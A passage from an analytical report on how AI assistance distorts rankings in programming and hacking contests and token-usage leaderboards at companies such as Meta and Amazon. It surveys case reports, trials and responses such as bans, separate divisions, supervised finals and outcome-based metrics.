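None of these trials gave participants a public ranking, so they offer limited evidence about contests. If an experimenter gave AI to random individuals in a contest, those individuals could lower the ratings of contestants without it, whose results would then no longer show what happens in a contest without AI. To measure the effect on a ranking, the experimenter would have to randomly choose which contests allow AI and test everyone's unassisted skill separately.

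Incentives could change the results in either direction. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues lost nothing by giving up, whereas a contestant who cares about a rating may keep trying after the AI is removed. That contestant also has more reason to ask the AI for the answer while it is available.

The trials were also short, with most lasting minutes or hours and the school experiment running for only four sessions. Longer-term evidence comes from studies without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports, from a commercial maths platform's data over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of several colonoscopy centres, where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres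 introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. As with picoCTF's returning contestants, other things may have changed over the same period. A randomised trial could establish the cause only if some participants went without AI for years, and METR has already struggled to find developers willing to work without it on half their tasks.

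## Case reports from competitors and employees

Controlled trials leave out the public rankings and worries about job security that people face in real contests and companies. Competitors and employees have described these pressures in blog posts and interviews with journalists.

A case report can show that something happens, and often how, but not how common it is. Suppose only one in a hundred of Meta's roughly 85,000 employees ran AI tools pointlessly to look busy. A reporter could still choose among about 850 people, and quotes from five of them would read the same as if everyone did it. People with a grievance also have more reason to write an essay or talk to a journalist.

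### A former top competitor's complaint

*The CTF scene is dead*, dated 1 May 2026, is by a competitor who won their first event, a 48-hour solo competition, by solving everything in two hours. They later played for TheHackersCrew, an international team that regularly finished in the top ten of major events until the end of 2025. The writer therefore knows top-level competition well, but also has a high standing in it to lose.

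The essay describes how AI took over more of the work with each generation of models. After GPT-4 came out, a single prompt could solve many medium challenges, but the hard ones still decided events. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve almost all the medium challenges and some of the hard ones. Teams wrote programs that started a copy of it on every challenge as soon as an event opened, and people worked on whatever it didn't solve. The writer thought the strongest version of GPT-5.5 had a good chance, within a 48-hour event, of solving even challenges that Hack The Box rates "insane".

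The writer accepts tools in general but objects to a model that does the reasoning and leaves the person to copy the flag. The writer thinks a team's ranking now depends partly on whether it is willing to run agents and how many it can afford, which makes open online events "pay-to-win". sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), by a lead challenge designer for another competition, similarly reports that nearly all of the designer's friends thought nobody could place well in one 2026 qualifier without AI.

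The essay's other complaint is about beginners. They used to see themselves place higher on the scoreboard as they learned, and could eventually join a better team. If automated teams fill the upper places, honest effort brings beginners little visible progress, and they are tempted to use AI before they have learned the skills it replaces.

ropbear, in *Learning-focused CTFs are Facing a Restructure*, separates these complaints. ropbear accepts that a top competition between agent systems may just reflect the times, but worries about contests meant for teaching, where rivalry motivates newcomers to learn. ropbear had been working on the post since April and, according to an earlier version, *The Changing Landscape of CTF-Based Learning*, cut the overlapping parts when the essay became popular. The two accounts are therefore at least partly independent.

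Neither writer has data on beginners' motivation. picoCTF's newcomers solved far more hard challenges in 2026, but that doesn't show whether they learned more or less. The essay also mentions strong teams that have stopped competing. This would matter if it were widespread, but teams break up when members graduate or get busy, too.

### How one player competed at BSidesSF

Include Security's account of BSidesSF 2026 is easier to assess because the competitor explains exactly what they did. At the 2025 event, almost half the players in the room seemed to have ChatGPT open, but ChatGPT could solve only the easy challenges. A year later, the competitor decided they had no chance without an AI agent.

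The competitor installed a large set of hacking tools on a virtual machine, had AI write a script to download the challenges, and started Claude Code in a separate window for each challenge. They gave each agent a one-line prompt to solve the challenge and keep track of its progress. They switched between windows, occasionally steered an agent in a better direction, and tried some of the more interesting challenges by hand.

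A $100-a-month subscription provided just enough usage for the whole event. The agents solved some challenges that the competitor thinks would almost certainly have gone unsolved in 2025, and every challenge in 2026 had at least 25 solves. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that Veria Labs, which finished first among 688 teams, ran several models on each challenge at once and published its software.

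This supports the claim that a player needs agents to compete, but suggests that "pay-to-win" is only partly right. Solving nearly every challenge cost about $100, which many hobbyists can afford. Spending more made solving faster, and speed decided the order among the 16 teams with perfect scores, who were competing for a first prize of $1,500.

Spending on AI also varies between events. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax reports that fewer than 30% of survey respondents after Ph0wn, a competition cryptax helps organise, had a paid AI account. At the more competitive Insomni'hack, nearly all teams seemed to have one. But cryptax had not heard of any team buying a subscription just for a competition, since most reused one from work or a friend.

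### The case for competing with AI

People who defend AI in competitions point out that hackers have always used tools. *The Death of the CTF*, a white paper, argues that the best players always won by automating the repetitive parts and saving their attention for the rest. By this account, agents are a much more powerful form of that automation, and the skill becomes "architectural", meaning the ability to design and direct a system that does the hacking. Competitions between hacking programs are also older than language models. Shapira recalls that in 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held one with no human operators and a first prize of $2 million.

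The white paper also analyses how long it took for someone to gain full control of each of 423 practice machines on Hack The Box. After ChatGPT's release, the median time was 47% lower for easy machines, 32% lower for medium, 27% lower for hard and 67% lower for those rated insane. The drop was larger for easy machines than for hard ones, and the figure for insane machines is based on only 15 released after ChatGPT. The paper nevertheless says that the drop grows with difficulty, and gives this as one reason for attributing much of it to AI.

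Solve times were falling before ChatGPT. The paper estimates a decline of 16.5% a year from 2017 to 2025. At that steady rate, times would have fallen by roughly half between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one. Times in three of the four groups fell by less than that. These figures are weak evidence of a sudden change due to AI, and they fit better with the paper's other claim, that players had been automating all along. The data also end in October 2025, before the changes criticized in the essay.

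A second argument is that directing AI is itself a skill, which employers want and some people have more of than others. One team told cryptax that AI had solved a Ph0wn challenge without help, while three other teams said AI had been no use on the same challenge. Shapira cites Hack The Box data in which some weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI, and says such teams can lose time by following agents into dead ends.

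In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges and gave the 41 participants in their study the same AI assistant. Some people who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot for security challenges earned competitive scores, while others with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. People with more expertise wrote more detailed prompts and got better results. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking people how many security challenges they had solved with AI, so this measure partly reflects practice at solving challenges. The groups were also small, with only three people counting as hacking experts.

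Defenders also argue that solving a fixed puzzle is a poor guide to whether AI can do a security professional's job. Include Security do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Unlike a competitor, they write, a tester looks for many unknown faults in a system that may have millions of lines of code, with no flag to confirm that a finding is real. Testers must also explain to the client how serious each fault is, and they can do real damage if they attack a system they have no permission to touch.

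BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws that Shapira cites, supports the same conclusion. The best results were 90% for repairing a known flaw and 67.5% for exploiting one, but only 12.5% for finding one independently. But such figures go out of date quickly. In DARPA's 2025 competition, automated systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and Kovacs reported that by December 2026 OpenAI's models had beaten the UK's hardest simulated network. Include Security also sells penetration tests, so it has a commercial interest in the view that these tests need experienced people.

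Even if this argument is right about the profession, it doesn't show that competition rankings still measure skill. If competitions differ so much from the job, a high placing was only limited evidence of professional ability even before AI. It did show that someone on the team understood the techniques, but an agent can now supply much of that understanding.

### What the two sides disagree about

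Both sides agree that agents solve many of the challenges and that placing high now requires less of the old skill. They disagree about whether that skill still matters and whether the new ranking measures any lasting skill.

The defenders' own evidence suggests that the old skill still matters. In Tang and colleagues' competition, eight of the ten highest-scoring individuals had attended two or fewer competitions before, but nearly all of them reported at least moderate knowledge of the subject. If people need this knowledge to direct AI well, the dispute is mostly about how they will acquire it. The essay argues that they have to struggle without AI, and recommends practice platforms where nobody gains much by cheating. Tang and colleagues saw some novices use the assistant to learn missing concepts and then solve challenges they could not have solved otherwise. Both can be right, since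 much also depended on how people used the assistant in the trials with programmers and students.

Players seem divided over AI. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) reports that twice as many players at HFCTF, a Canadian competition, signed up for the scoreboard without AI as for the one with it. In cryptax's survey, however, 80% expressed no objection to AI. That figure includes the 30% who said they wanted to learn from a few challenges "with or without AI", and excludes anyone who had already quit because of AI. cryptax also saw AI on the screens of players who publicly claimed to avoid it, so what players say about AI may not match what they do.

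On the second disagreement, the essay argues that the scoreboard isn't a good measure of AI skill, because most of the software that co-ordinates agents is freely available or easy to produce with AI. Tang and colleagues provide some support for this. They also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same challenges, without human help. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run. Poor prompts had held back many of the human participants, whereas the agents wrote their own prompts. Skill at prompting did matter in that competition, but the best combination could already replace most of it.

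Building better agent software is also a skill, but rivals can download the software before the next event, whereas each competitor has to learn cryptography for themselves. Organisers could test whether the new ranking measures a lasting skill by giving every team the same models and budget at several events and checking whether the same teams keep finishing near the top, including after new models come out. Ordinary rankings can't show this, because a team with more money could also finish near the top every time.

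### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Some 2026 case reports from companies concern token counts. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, describes "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that a Meta employee built independently to track token use among more than 85,000 staff. It listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

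The leaderboard disappeared two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta removed it after a backlash. But Meta told Munis that the employee had decided to take it down and that the company had not asked for its removal. The notice on the page attributed the removal to data being shared outside the company and did not mention waste.

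Published estimates of the cost are very rough. Gergely estimates $900 million at list prices, while Munis's rate of $5 per million tokens gives about $300 million. Meta probably paid less than either. The distribution of tokens among employees is more informative. The average works out to about 700 million tokens per employee, while the top user had 281 billion, roughly 400 times as many.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were giving an in-house agent tool, MeshClaw, unnecessary work to raise their token counts. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* adds that the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun to track tokens on internal leaderboards. One employee described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Roytburg's (2026) *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* reports that Amazon had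 told staff the counts would not affect performance reviews, but that several thought managers were watching the counts anyway.

Amazon dropped a leaderboard called KiroRank in May. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the company published guidelines in October calling counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. The guidelines confirm that Amazon considered such targets a problem, but nearly all the evidence that employees actually wasted tokens comes from anonymous sources.

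Gergely's interviews are the most detailed. Engineers at Meta said that many colleagues ran agents for little or no result, and that people near the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. A Microsoft engineer, who was fairly new and afraid of seeming to use too little AI, admitted to asking AI questions already answered in the documentation, prototyping features only to discard them, and using an agent for work that was faster by hand. This account is better evidence than the remarks from Meta because the engineer was describing their own behaviour and had little to gain from admitting it, though it comes from only one person in a very large workforce.

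An engineer at Salesforce described a widget that showed each person's spending on AI tools next to an expected minimum, recently $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Many developers reportedly looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average, which keeps pushing the average up. If everyone spent 10% more than the previous month's average, spending would triple within a year, even if nobody was trying to spend the most.

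None of this shows how much of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was wasted. The company could estimate that by checking a random sample of the recorded prompts, which Gergely says employees can view.

### An input that became a target

Token leaderboards are an example of Goodhart's law. Before anyone ranked employees by tokens, a heavy user was probably someone who had found a lot for AI to do, so the count was somewhat informative. Once employees believed managers were watching it, they had a reason to raise it whether or not they had useful work for the AI. Tokens are also an input, like hours at a desk, so the count can rise without any benefit to the company.

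Gergely compares the trend to the old practice of counting lines of code, which programmers could inflate with boilerplate. That took some effort, since somebody had to write or copy the extra lines and get them past a reviewer, just as a person who pads their hours has to stay at the office. An agent can use tokens for hours after one instruction, while its user does something else. The top Meta user's total averages about 108,000 tokens a second, day and night. Much of this was probably text that agents read repeatedly, but no person could have produced or even skimmed that much.

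Spence's model assumes that people bear the cost of a signal themselves. Here the employer pays for the tokens, so raising the expected minimum mostly raises the employer's own bill.

Wasteful token use should be easier to fix than AI use in hacking competitions, where players would still use agents to win even if nobody tracked it. Someone who wastes tokens only to look busy has no reason to continue once the count stops mattering. Amazon could therefore roughly estimate the waste by comparing token use before and after it closed KiroRank, provided employees believed that managers had stopped looking.

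### Why executives measure AI use

The best argument for measuring AI use is that people are slow to change how they work. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticized Amazon's reported leaderboard but told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. If a company's immediate aim is for everyone to try the tools, use is the goal itself rather than a proxy.

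This justifies a target like Amazon's, for 80% of developers to use AI weekly, much better than it justifies a token ranking. A developer can meet a weekly-use target with one trivial request that costs almost nothing, while a token count has no upper limit. One long-serving Meta engineer suspects the leaderboard was really meant to generate records of AI use for training Meta's own models. Gergely found no confirmation of this, and pointless tasks would presumably make poor training data.

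Other executives defend high token spending itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, and Munis notes that Huang didn't explain the 50% figure. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive.

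If an engineer costs twice as much but becomes five times as productive, the cost per unit of output falls by 60%. If the real gain is only 1.5 times, the cost per unit rises by a third. The defence of the spending therefore depends on the productivity figure, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed. One exceptional engineer is also weak evidence of what would happen if the company pushed everyone to spend as much.

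Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, gives a more practical defence of tracking usage. The company celebrated its heaviest users in 2025, and Thawar looked into whether they had built something great. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar told Gergely that a sudden rise in someone's spending had also revealed runaway agents and faults in Shopify's systems. A count is quite good evidence for that purpose, because it is only used to decide where to look.

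Amazon's October guidelines take a similar position. They reject tokens as a target but say that measures of AI use "correlate well with the outputs that matter". These views are consistent, since Goodhart's law is about correlations that hold until people act on them. The guidelines suggest that managers look at the heaviest and lightest AI users on their teams and ask whether the heaviest are producing correspondingly more, which still requires managers to judge what each person's work is worth.

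## What organisers and managers have tried instead

Amazon could close its token leaderboard without losing much, but contests need a ranking, so organisers have changed the rules, the setting or the tasks instead. Most of these changes date from 2026 and few have published results, so their likely effects matter as much as the known ones.

### Online bans

The Codeforces rule of September 2024 is meant to keep ratings dependent on contestants' own reasoning. As MikeMirzayanov set it out, contestants may use AI to translate a problem, complete syntax or write simple boilerplate. They may not give a model any part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it why the judge rejected their code. The rule applies only during contests, so people can still practise with AI.

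This rule places little burden on honest contestants, but Codeforces has limited means of enforcing it. Under the announcement, matching code from two contestants counts as evidence of cheating unless the code was public before the round. The site used this check before language models, and it gives only indirect evidence of AI use. In a comment, MikeMirzayanov conceded that an online contest can't strictly enforce all its rules, and that the site can't tell whether someone is working alone or with a large team. Removal rates did not jump after the announcement, but that is weak evidence of how many people obeyed the rule.

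*The no-LLM policy*, from the hacking competition LakeCTF, is stricter and forbids all LLM use except machine translation. The organisers considered allowing only free models, but thought a total ban would be clearer and pointed out that free models might improve. They say they won't enforce the ban, arguing that competitions have always had to trust players not to share flags or get outside help.

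Organisers can ban AI without enforcing the ban, which takes almost no money or effort and avoids punishing anyone by mistake. This may be enough for players who just want a contest without AI, and LakeCTF reports that every team in its final wanted something to change. But a recruiter who sees the final standings has only the teams' word that they followed the ban.

The student competition RITSEC 2026 let players ask a chatbot to explain general concepts but banned them from giving it challenge files. To enforce this ban, the lead challenge designer checked the top 15 to 20 teams for suspicious results every few hours, and the organisers asked some teams to explain their solutions. After the event, the designer extended the check to roughly the top 50. The organisers disqualified a little over a hundred of about 800 teams, mostly for submitting plausible-looking flags that a model had made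 up.

Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's ranking, 36 took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them (78%), compared with about 13% of the whole field. The organisers concentrated their checks on the top of the scoreboard, so the difference doesn't show that leading teams cheat more. The designer is confident that checking the whole field would have caught many more.

About twenty teams appealed their disqualification, and one succeeded. Some teams hadn't read the rule. In others, a few members had used AI and lied to their teammates about it, so a team's disqualification, like a high placing, is only indirect evidence about any one member.

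RITSEC shows that organisers can change a ranking drastically if they put in enough effort. It is weaker evidence that the remaining teams worked without AI. The designer didn't think the policy would suit most events and didn't know whether the checks would still work six months later.

### Separate divisions at AtCoder

AtCoder's heuristic contests set open-ended optimisation tasks, in which contestants keep improving an approximate solution. In rules published in June 2025, AtCoder (2025) welcomed the use of AI to suggest strategies and write code, but barred contestants from automating the trial and error by having a model repeatedly improve a solution based on its scores.

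A year later, this limit had become hard to apply. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that some ordinary chat services now test and improve code on their own when given a standard prompt. So a contestant could break the rule by accident. AtCoder planned to ban AI from short heuristic contests and allow standard chat services in long ones, but withdrew the plan for long contests on 30 July.

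AtCoder then asked contestants about splitting its long contests into a human-only division and an AI division. Under the proposal in its *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), the divisions would share a problem and a standings page but have separate ratings. Even the AI division would exclude software built for these contests, such as ALE-Agent. Sakana AI, which developed ALE-Agent, reports that the software had won one contest against 804 people, using about $1,300 of computing.

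AtCoder has adopted only part of this. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans AI in short contests from 29 August 2026, except for translation and a few approved code-completion tools. It confirms the plan for two divisions in long contests but gives no date, because AtCoder has to change its contest system first.

Separate ratings would make it clearer what each number means, provided people enter the right division. They could help even if some people still cheated in the human-only division. In the earlier example, where 10% of contestants secretly use AI, an honest contestant's apparent loss would fall from 31 points to 6 or 7 if four-fifths of those users moved to an AI division.

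A separate category for AI-assisted competitors may not attract many of them. Someone who uses AI to get a rating that employers will mistake for unassisted skill has no reason to switch. KalmarCTF, a hacking competition, reduced the incentive to lie by offering no prizes on its scoreboard for teams that declared low AI use. That works only if outsiders don't reward a high place on that scoreboard either.

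Contest site organisers interviewed by Pan and colleagues also had doubts. One warned that an AI division would favour people who can afford premium models, and another that a human-only division would still have undetected cheating and false accusations. AtCoder shares the concern about money, and may offer an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and forbid other AI services once AI is cheap enough.

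An equal allowance would make the AI division a fairer test of how well people work with AI. As in the linear model, however, its scores could still be weak evidence of how skilled people are without AI.

### Supervised contests and the chess precedent

Supervised contests can give much better evidence of unassisted skill, because supervisors can see how contestants work. The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), which selects the American team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, moved towards supervision in its 2025–26 season. *2025-2026 Finalists Announced* (2026) describes three online contests followed by a supervised, invitation-only final that counted the most.

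USACO also expects to make contestants earn their standing each year, according to Harker Aquila's *STEM Spotlight programming club gears up for USACO amid contest rules rewrite*, a student newspaper report. Until now, a contestant who reached platinum, the top level, kept it forever. A dated award is easier to interpret because a recruiter can look up the conditions under which the contestant earned it.

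The online rounds still decide who gets an invitation. If 10 of 100 places go to people who relied on AI, those 10 will probably do badly in the final, but 10 honest contestants will already have missed their chance. Organisers could reduce this problem by inviting more people, but they would have to pay for more rooms, supervisors and travel.

Organisers can also check online ratings against supervised results. Pan and colleagues suggest a review when someone's online rating jumps by more than 500 points while their supervised results stay low. Such a gap doesn't prove cheating, since people can also do badly under supervision because of nerves or an unfamiliar keyboard.

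Local events are a cheaper option. Kearns and colleagues want to put more weight on contests such as Classroom CTF, in which participants know one another and can agree on how to use AI. These contests rely on social pressure instead of detection software. They would suit a teacher who wants to know how a class is doing, but wins in different classrooms aren't comparable.

Seven of Pan and colleagues' interviewees compared programming contests to chess and similar games. People still compete in chess, even though IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Pan and colleagues attribute this to several layers of rules. Chess federations distinguish human-only from computer-assisted play. Statistical tests compare a player's moves with a chess program's choices and with the player's Elo rating, and expert arbiters decide the suspicious cases.

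Go federations have experts review individual games even when a test gives 99% certainty. This caution makes sense in a large field, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest players will flag about 100 of them in a tournament with 10,000 honest entrants.

Chess is good evidence that people will keep competing after machines have surpassed them. It is less helpful for deciding whether employers should keep using competition results, because a chess title mainly has to show that someone plays chess well, while recruiters use programming ratings to predict performance in jobs where AI is often allowed. The survival of chess tournaments also doesn't show how much cheating goes undetected in online chess.

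### Tasks that leave room for human decisions

Other organisers accept that contestants will use AI and look for tasks in which people still make a difference. AtCoder's Grand Contests, a series of difficult algorithm contests, once relied on choosing problems that AI couldn't solve instead of banning its use. After Grand Contest 073, an organiser admitted having been overconfident about finding good problems of this kind. AtCoder then extended its existing AI ban to the series in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025).

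Open-ended tasks have not been a reliable defence either. AtCoder chose a heuristic problem for its 2026 finals to help the human competitors, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system still won easily. The programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model the year before, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the winning score.

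The organisers of the ICFP Programming Contest, a 72-hour event, tried a new programming language, "littleman", in July 2026. Royalty (2026), in *I'm running a programming contest*, writes that they didn't want the winning strategy to be leaving an agent to run unattended for three days. They spent months designing the language, in which programs are two-dimensional drawings. Little men walk over instructions to carry them out and exchange data through pipes.

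Models can't have seen many littleman programs in training, and the spatial layout may also be difficult for them. But agents can read the textbook the organisers published, and the language won't be new if it is used again. The most useful test would be to let an unattended agent compete and see where it places. If it came near the top, the new language would have failed in its purpose.

In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) blames scoring. The security firm OtterSec has committed $100,000 to competitions that try new formats. Debono wants challenges that compare how well each team did, rather than ones that a team either solves or doesn't.

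In June 2026 Debono ran a trial challenge in which teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write bots to play against other teams. Such a game has no obvious ceiling, because teams can keep improving relative to one another. Debono reports that the leaderboard reflected effort well and that teams took different approaches. However, Debono wrote the challenge and gives no separate measure of effort to check the leaderboard against. It is also unclear how to extend the idea to areas such as cryptography.

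Kearns and colleagues cite researchers who favour attack-and-defence events because teams must repair live systems and make strategic decisions under pressure. Consistent with this view, Anthropic's agents came only seventh of eleven in the live defence contest in April 2026. But Debono warns that a competitive team needs at least a handful of people, that clever use of the scoring rules can matter more than finding weaknesses, and that AI can help teams copy one another's attacks.

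King-of-the-hill events, in which organisers repeatedly run each team's latest program and award points every round, have a different problem, which is that an early lead can outweigh a better program. Suppose the best program in each of 100 rounds earns 10 points and the second-best earns 5. A team that leads for the first 40 rounds with a simple program and then drops to second finishes with 700 points. A team that submits nothing until it has a much better program, then leads for the last 60 rounds, gets only 600. Debono suggests counting only each team's best rounds or making later rounds worth more.

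Finer scoring can separate teams that would otherwise tie, but a team with more money may still win because it can pay for agents to test more versions of its program.

### Asking people to explain their solutions

A person who can get an answer from AI may not be able to explain it. Kearns and colleagues are therefore developing challenges that require participants to explain their method and its limits as well as give a solution. They are also planning badges for progress through a sequence of topics. There are no results yet.

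They argue that the badges will be meaningful partly because the platform built many of the challenges before AI could solve them. This matters less than they suggest, since a learner can use a current model on an old challenge as easily as on a new one. A badge is better evidence if the learner earned it before such models existed, or while someone was watching.

The best experimental support for asking people to explain their work comes from the website-building trial, in which students' answers about their own code still indicated what they knew. Written explanations are weaker evidence than live ones, because AI can write them. At RITSEC, most teams that had to explain a suspicious solution sent text that the challenge authors thought AI had written, while teams that had done the work tended to explain it with enthusiasm.

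One contestant suggested to Pan and colleagues that organisers hold short oral checks on a random selection of accepted solutions. The rounds they studied averaged about 14,000 participants, so interviewing 1% of them for ten minutes each would take an expert about 24 hours per round. Someone who used AI in 50 rounds would have only a 40% chance of being interviewed at least once. Organisers would do better to interview people who finish near the top or want a certificate, and a recruiter can question a shortlisted candidate directly.

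A person's explanation of a solution is better evidence that they understand it than that they found it. They may perfectly understand a solution that AI found, even if they could never have found it themselves. Understanding may be enough for a job that is mostly checking AI's work.

### Outcomes instead of activity in engineering

Managers usually want to know whether a programmer's work was useful, rather than what the programmer could do without AI, so replacing activity counts with outcomes makes sense. LeadDev quotes an engineer whose friend worked on a company's documentation site. After many people began making changes with AI, the rate of change rose sharply, and readers complained that the documentation, which had been very good, was harder to navigate. A measure of how quickly readers found answers would probably have worsened even as the number of changes rose.

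Counting releases comes closer to measuring value than counting commits does, but a team can raise the count by splitting the same work into more releases. AI can also make releases easier to produce, as the surge in little-used iPhone apps suggests.

LeadDev recommends three measures that it thinks are still valid when AI does some of the work: time to recover from a failure, the share of bugs that reach the finished product, and outcomes for customers. It supports them with arguments and the views of engineering leaders, not data from companies that switched to them. The two reliability measures can also mislead even when nobody is cheating.

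Suppose a team has two serious outages in a year, each lasting five hours. The next year it has two more five-hour outages, plus eight minor ones that AI helps to fix in 15 minutes each. Its average recovery time falls from 5 hours to 1.2 hours, even though total downtime rises from 10 hours to 12 hours.

The share of bugs found after release has a similar weakness. If a team finds 20 of 100 bugs after release, the share is 20%. If AI-written code and AI testing raise the total to 300, with 30 found after release, the share falls to 10% even though customers encounter 50% more bugs. In both examples, the totals are more informative than the average or the percentage.

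Reliability is also a noisy measure. A team that averages four serious failures a quarter will have two or fewer in about 24% of quarters by chance, if the failures are independent. A manager who rewarded every such improvement would often be rewarding luck. Averaging over several years would reduce the noise, but by then the team, the product and the AI tools would have changed.

LeadDev calls value to customers the one thing AI cannot fake. Value itself is hard to fake, but managers have to measure it through figures such as visits or active accounts, which automated users can inflate. Sales also depend on price, advertising and competitors. A company can partly correct for these problems by giving a new feature to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups.

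Such an experiment measures the value of the feature but not what each person contributed to it. If six engineers, a designer and several agents worked on it, somebody still has to judge who did what. Outcomes are therefore more useful for deciding which projects to continue than for deciding who deserves a promotion.

### Why one metric can't serve every purpose

The table compares the repairs for three common uses of a score.

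| Repair | Certifying unassisted skill | Ranking people who work with AI | Judging useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online ban | Weak unless organisers can check compliance | Unsuitable | Very indirect |
| Separate divisions | The human-only division has the same weakness as a ban | Good if budgets are similar | Indirect |
| Supervised contest without AI | Strong for the skills tested | Unsuitable | Very indirect |
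| New tasks and relative scoring | Weak if contestants can use AI | Promising, but few results | Indirect |
| Live explanation | Good for understanding, weaker for discovery | Useful as a supplement | Indirect |
| Releases, reliability and use | Unsuitable | Possible for whole teams with similar work | Best, but slow and noisy |

No single score, however refined, can serve all three uses, because they can require different rankings of the same people. Suppose Ana solves eight of ten problems without AI and Ben solves five. With AI, Ana still solves eight but Ben solves nine. An employer who needs unassisted skill should prefer Ana, while an organiser ranking people on their work with AI should put Ben first. The Othello study found reversals of this kind in practice. Neither ranking determines which of them will write the software that customers find more useful, because that also depends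 on which problems each chooses to work on.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. If w is the weight on the assisted score, Ana's combined score is always 8 and Ben's is 5 + 4w, so Ben comes first only if w is above 0.75. Whoever picks the weight decides how much unassisted skill matters. Organisers could instead publish the two scores separately, along with the conditions under which people earned them, and let users of the scores decide.
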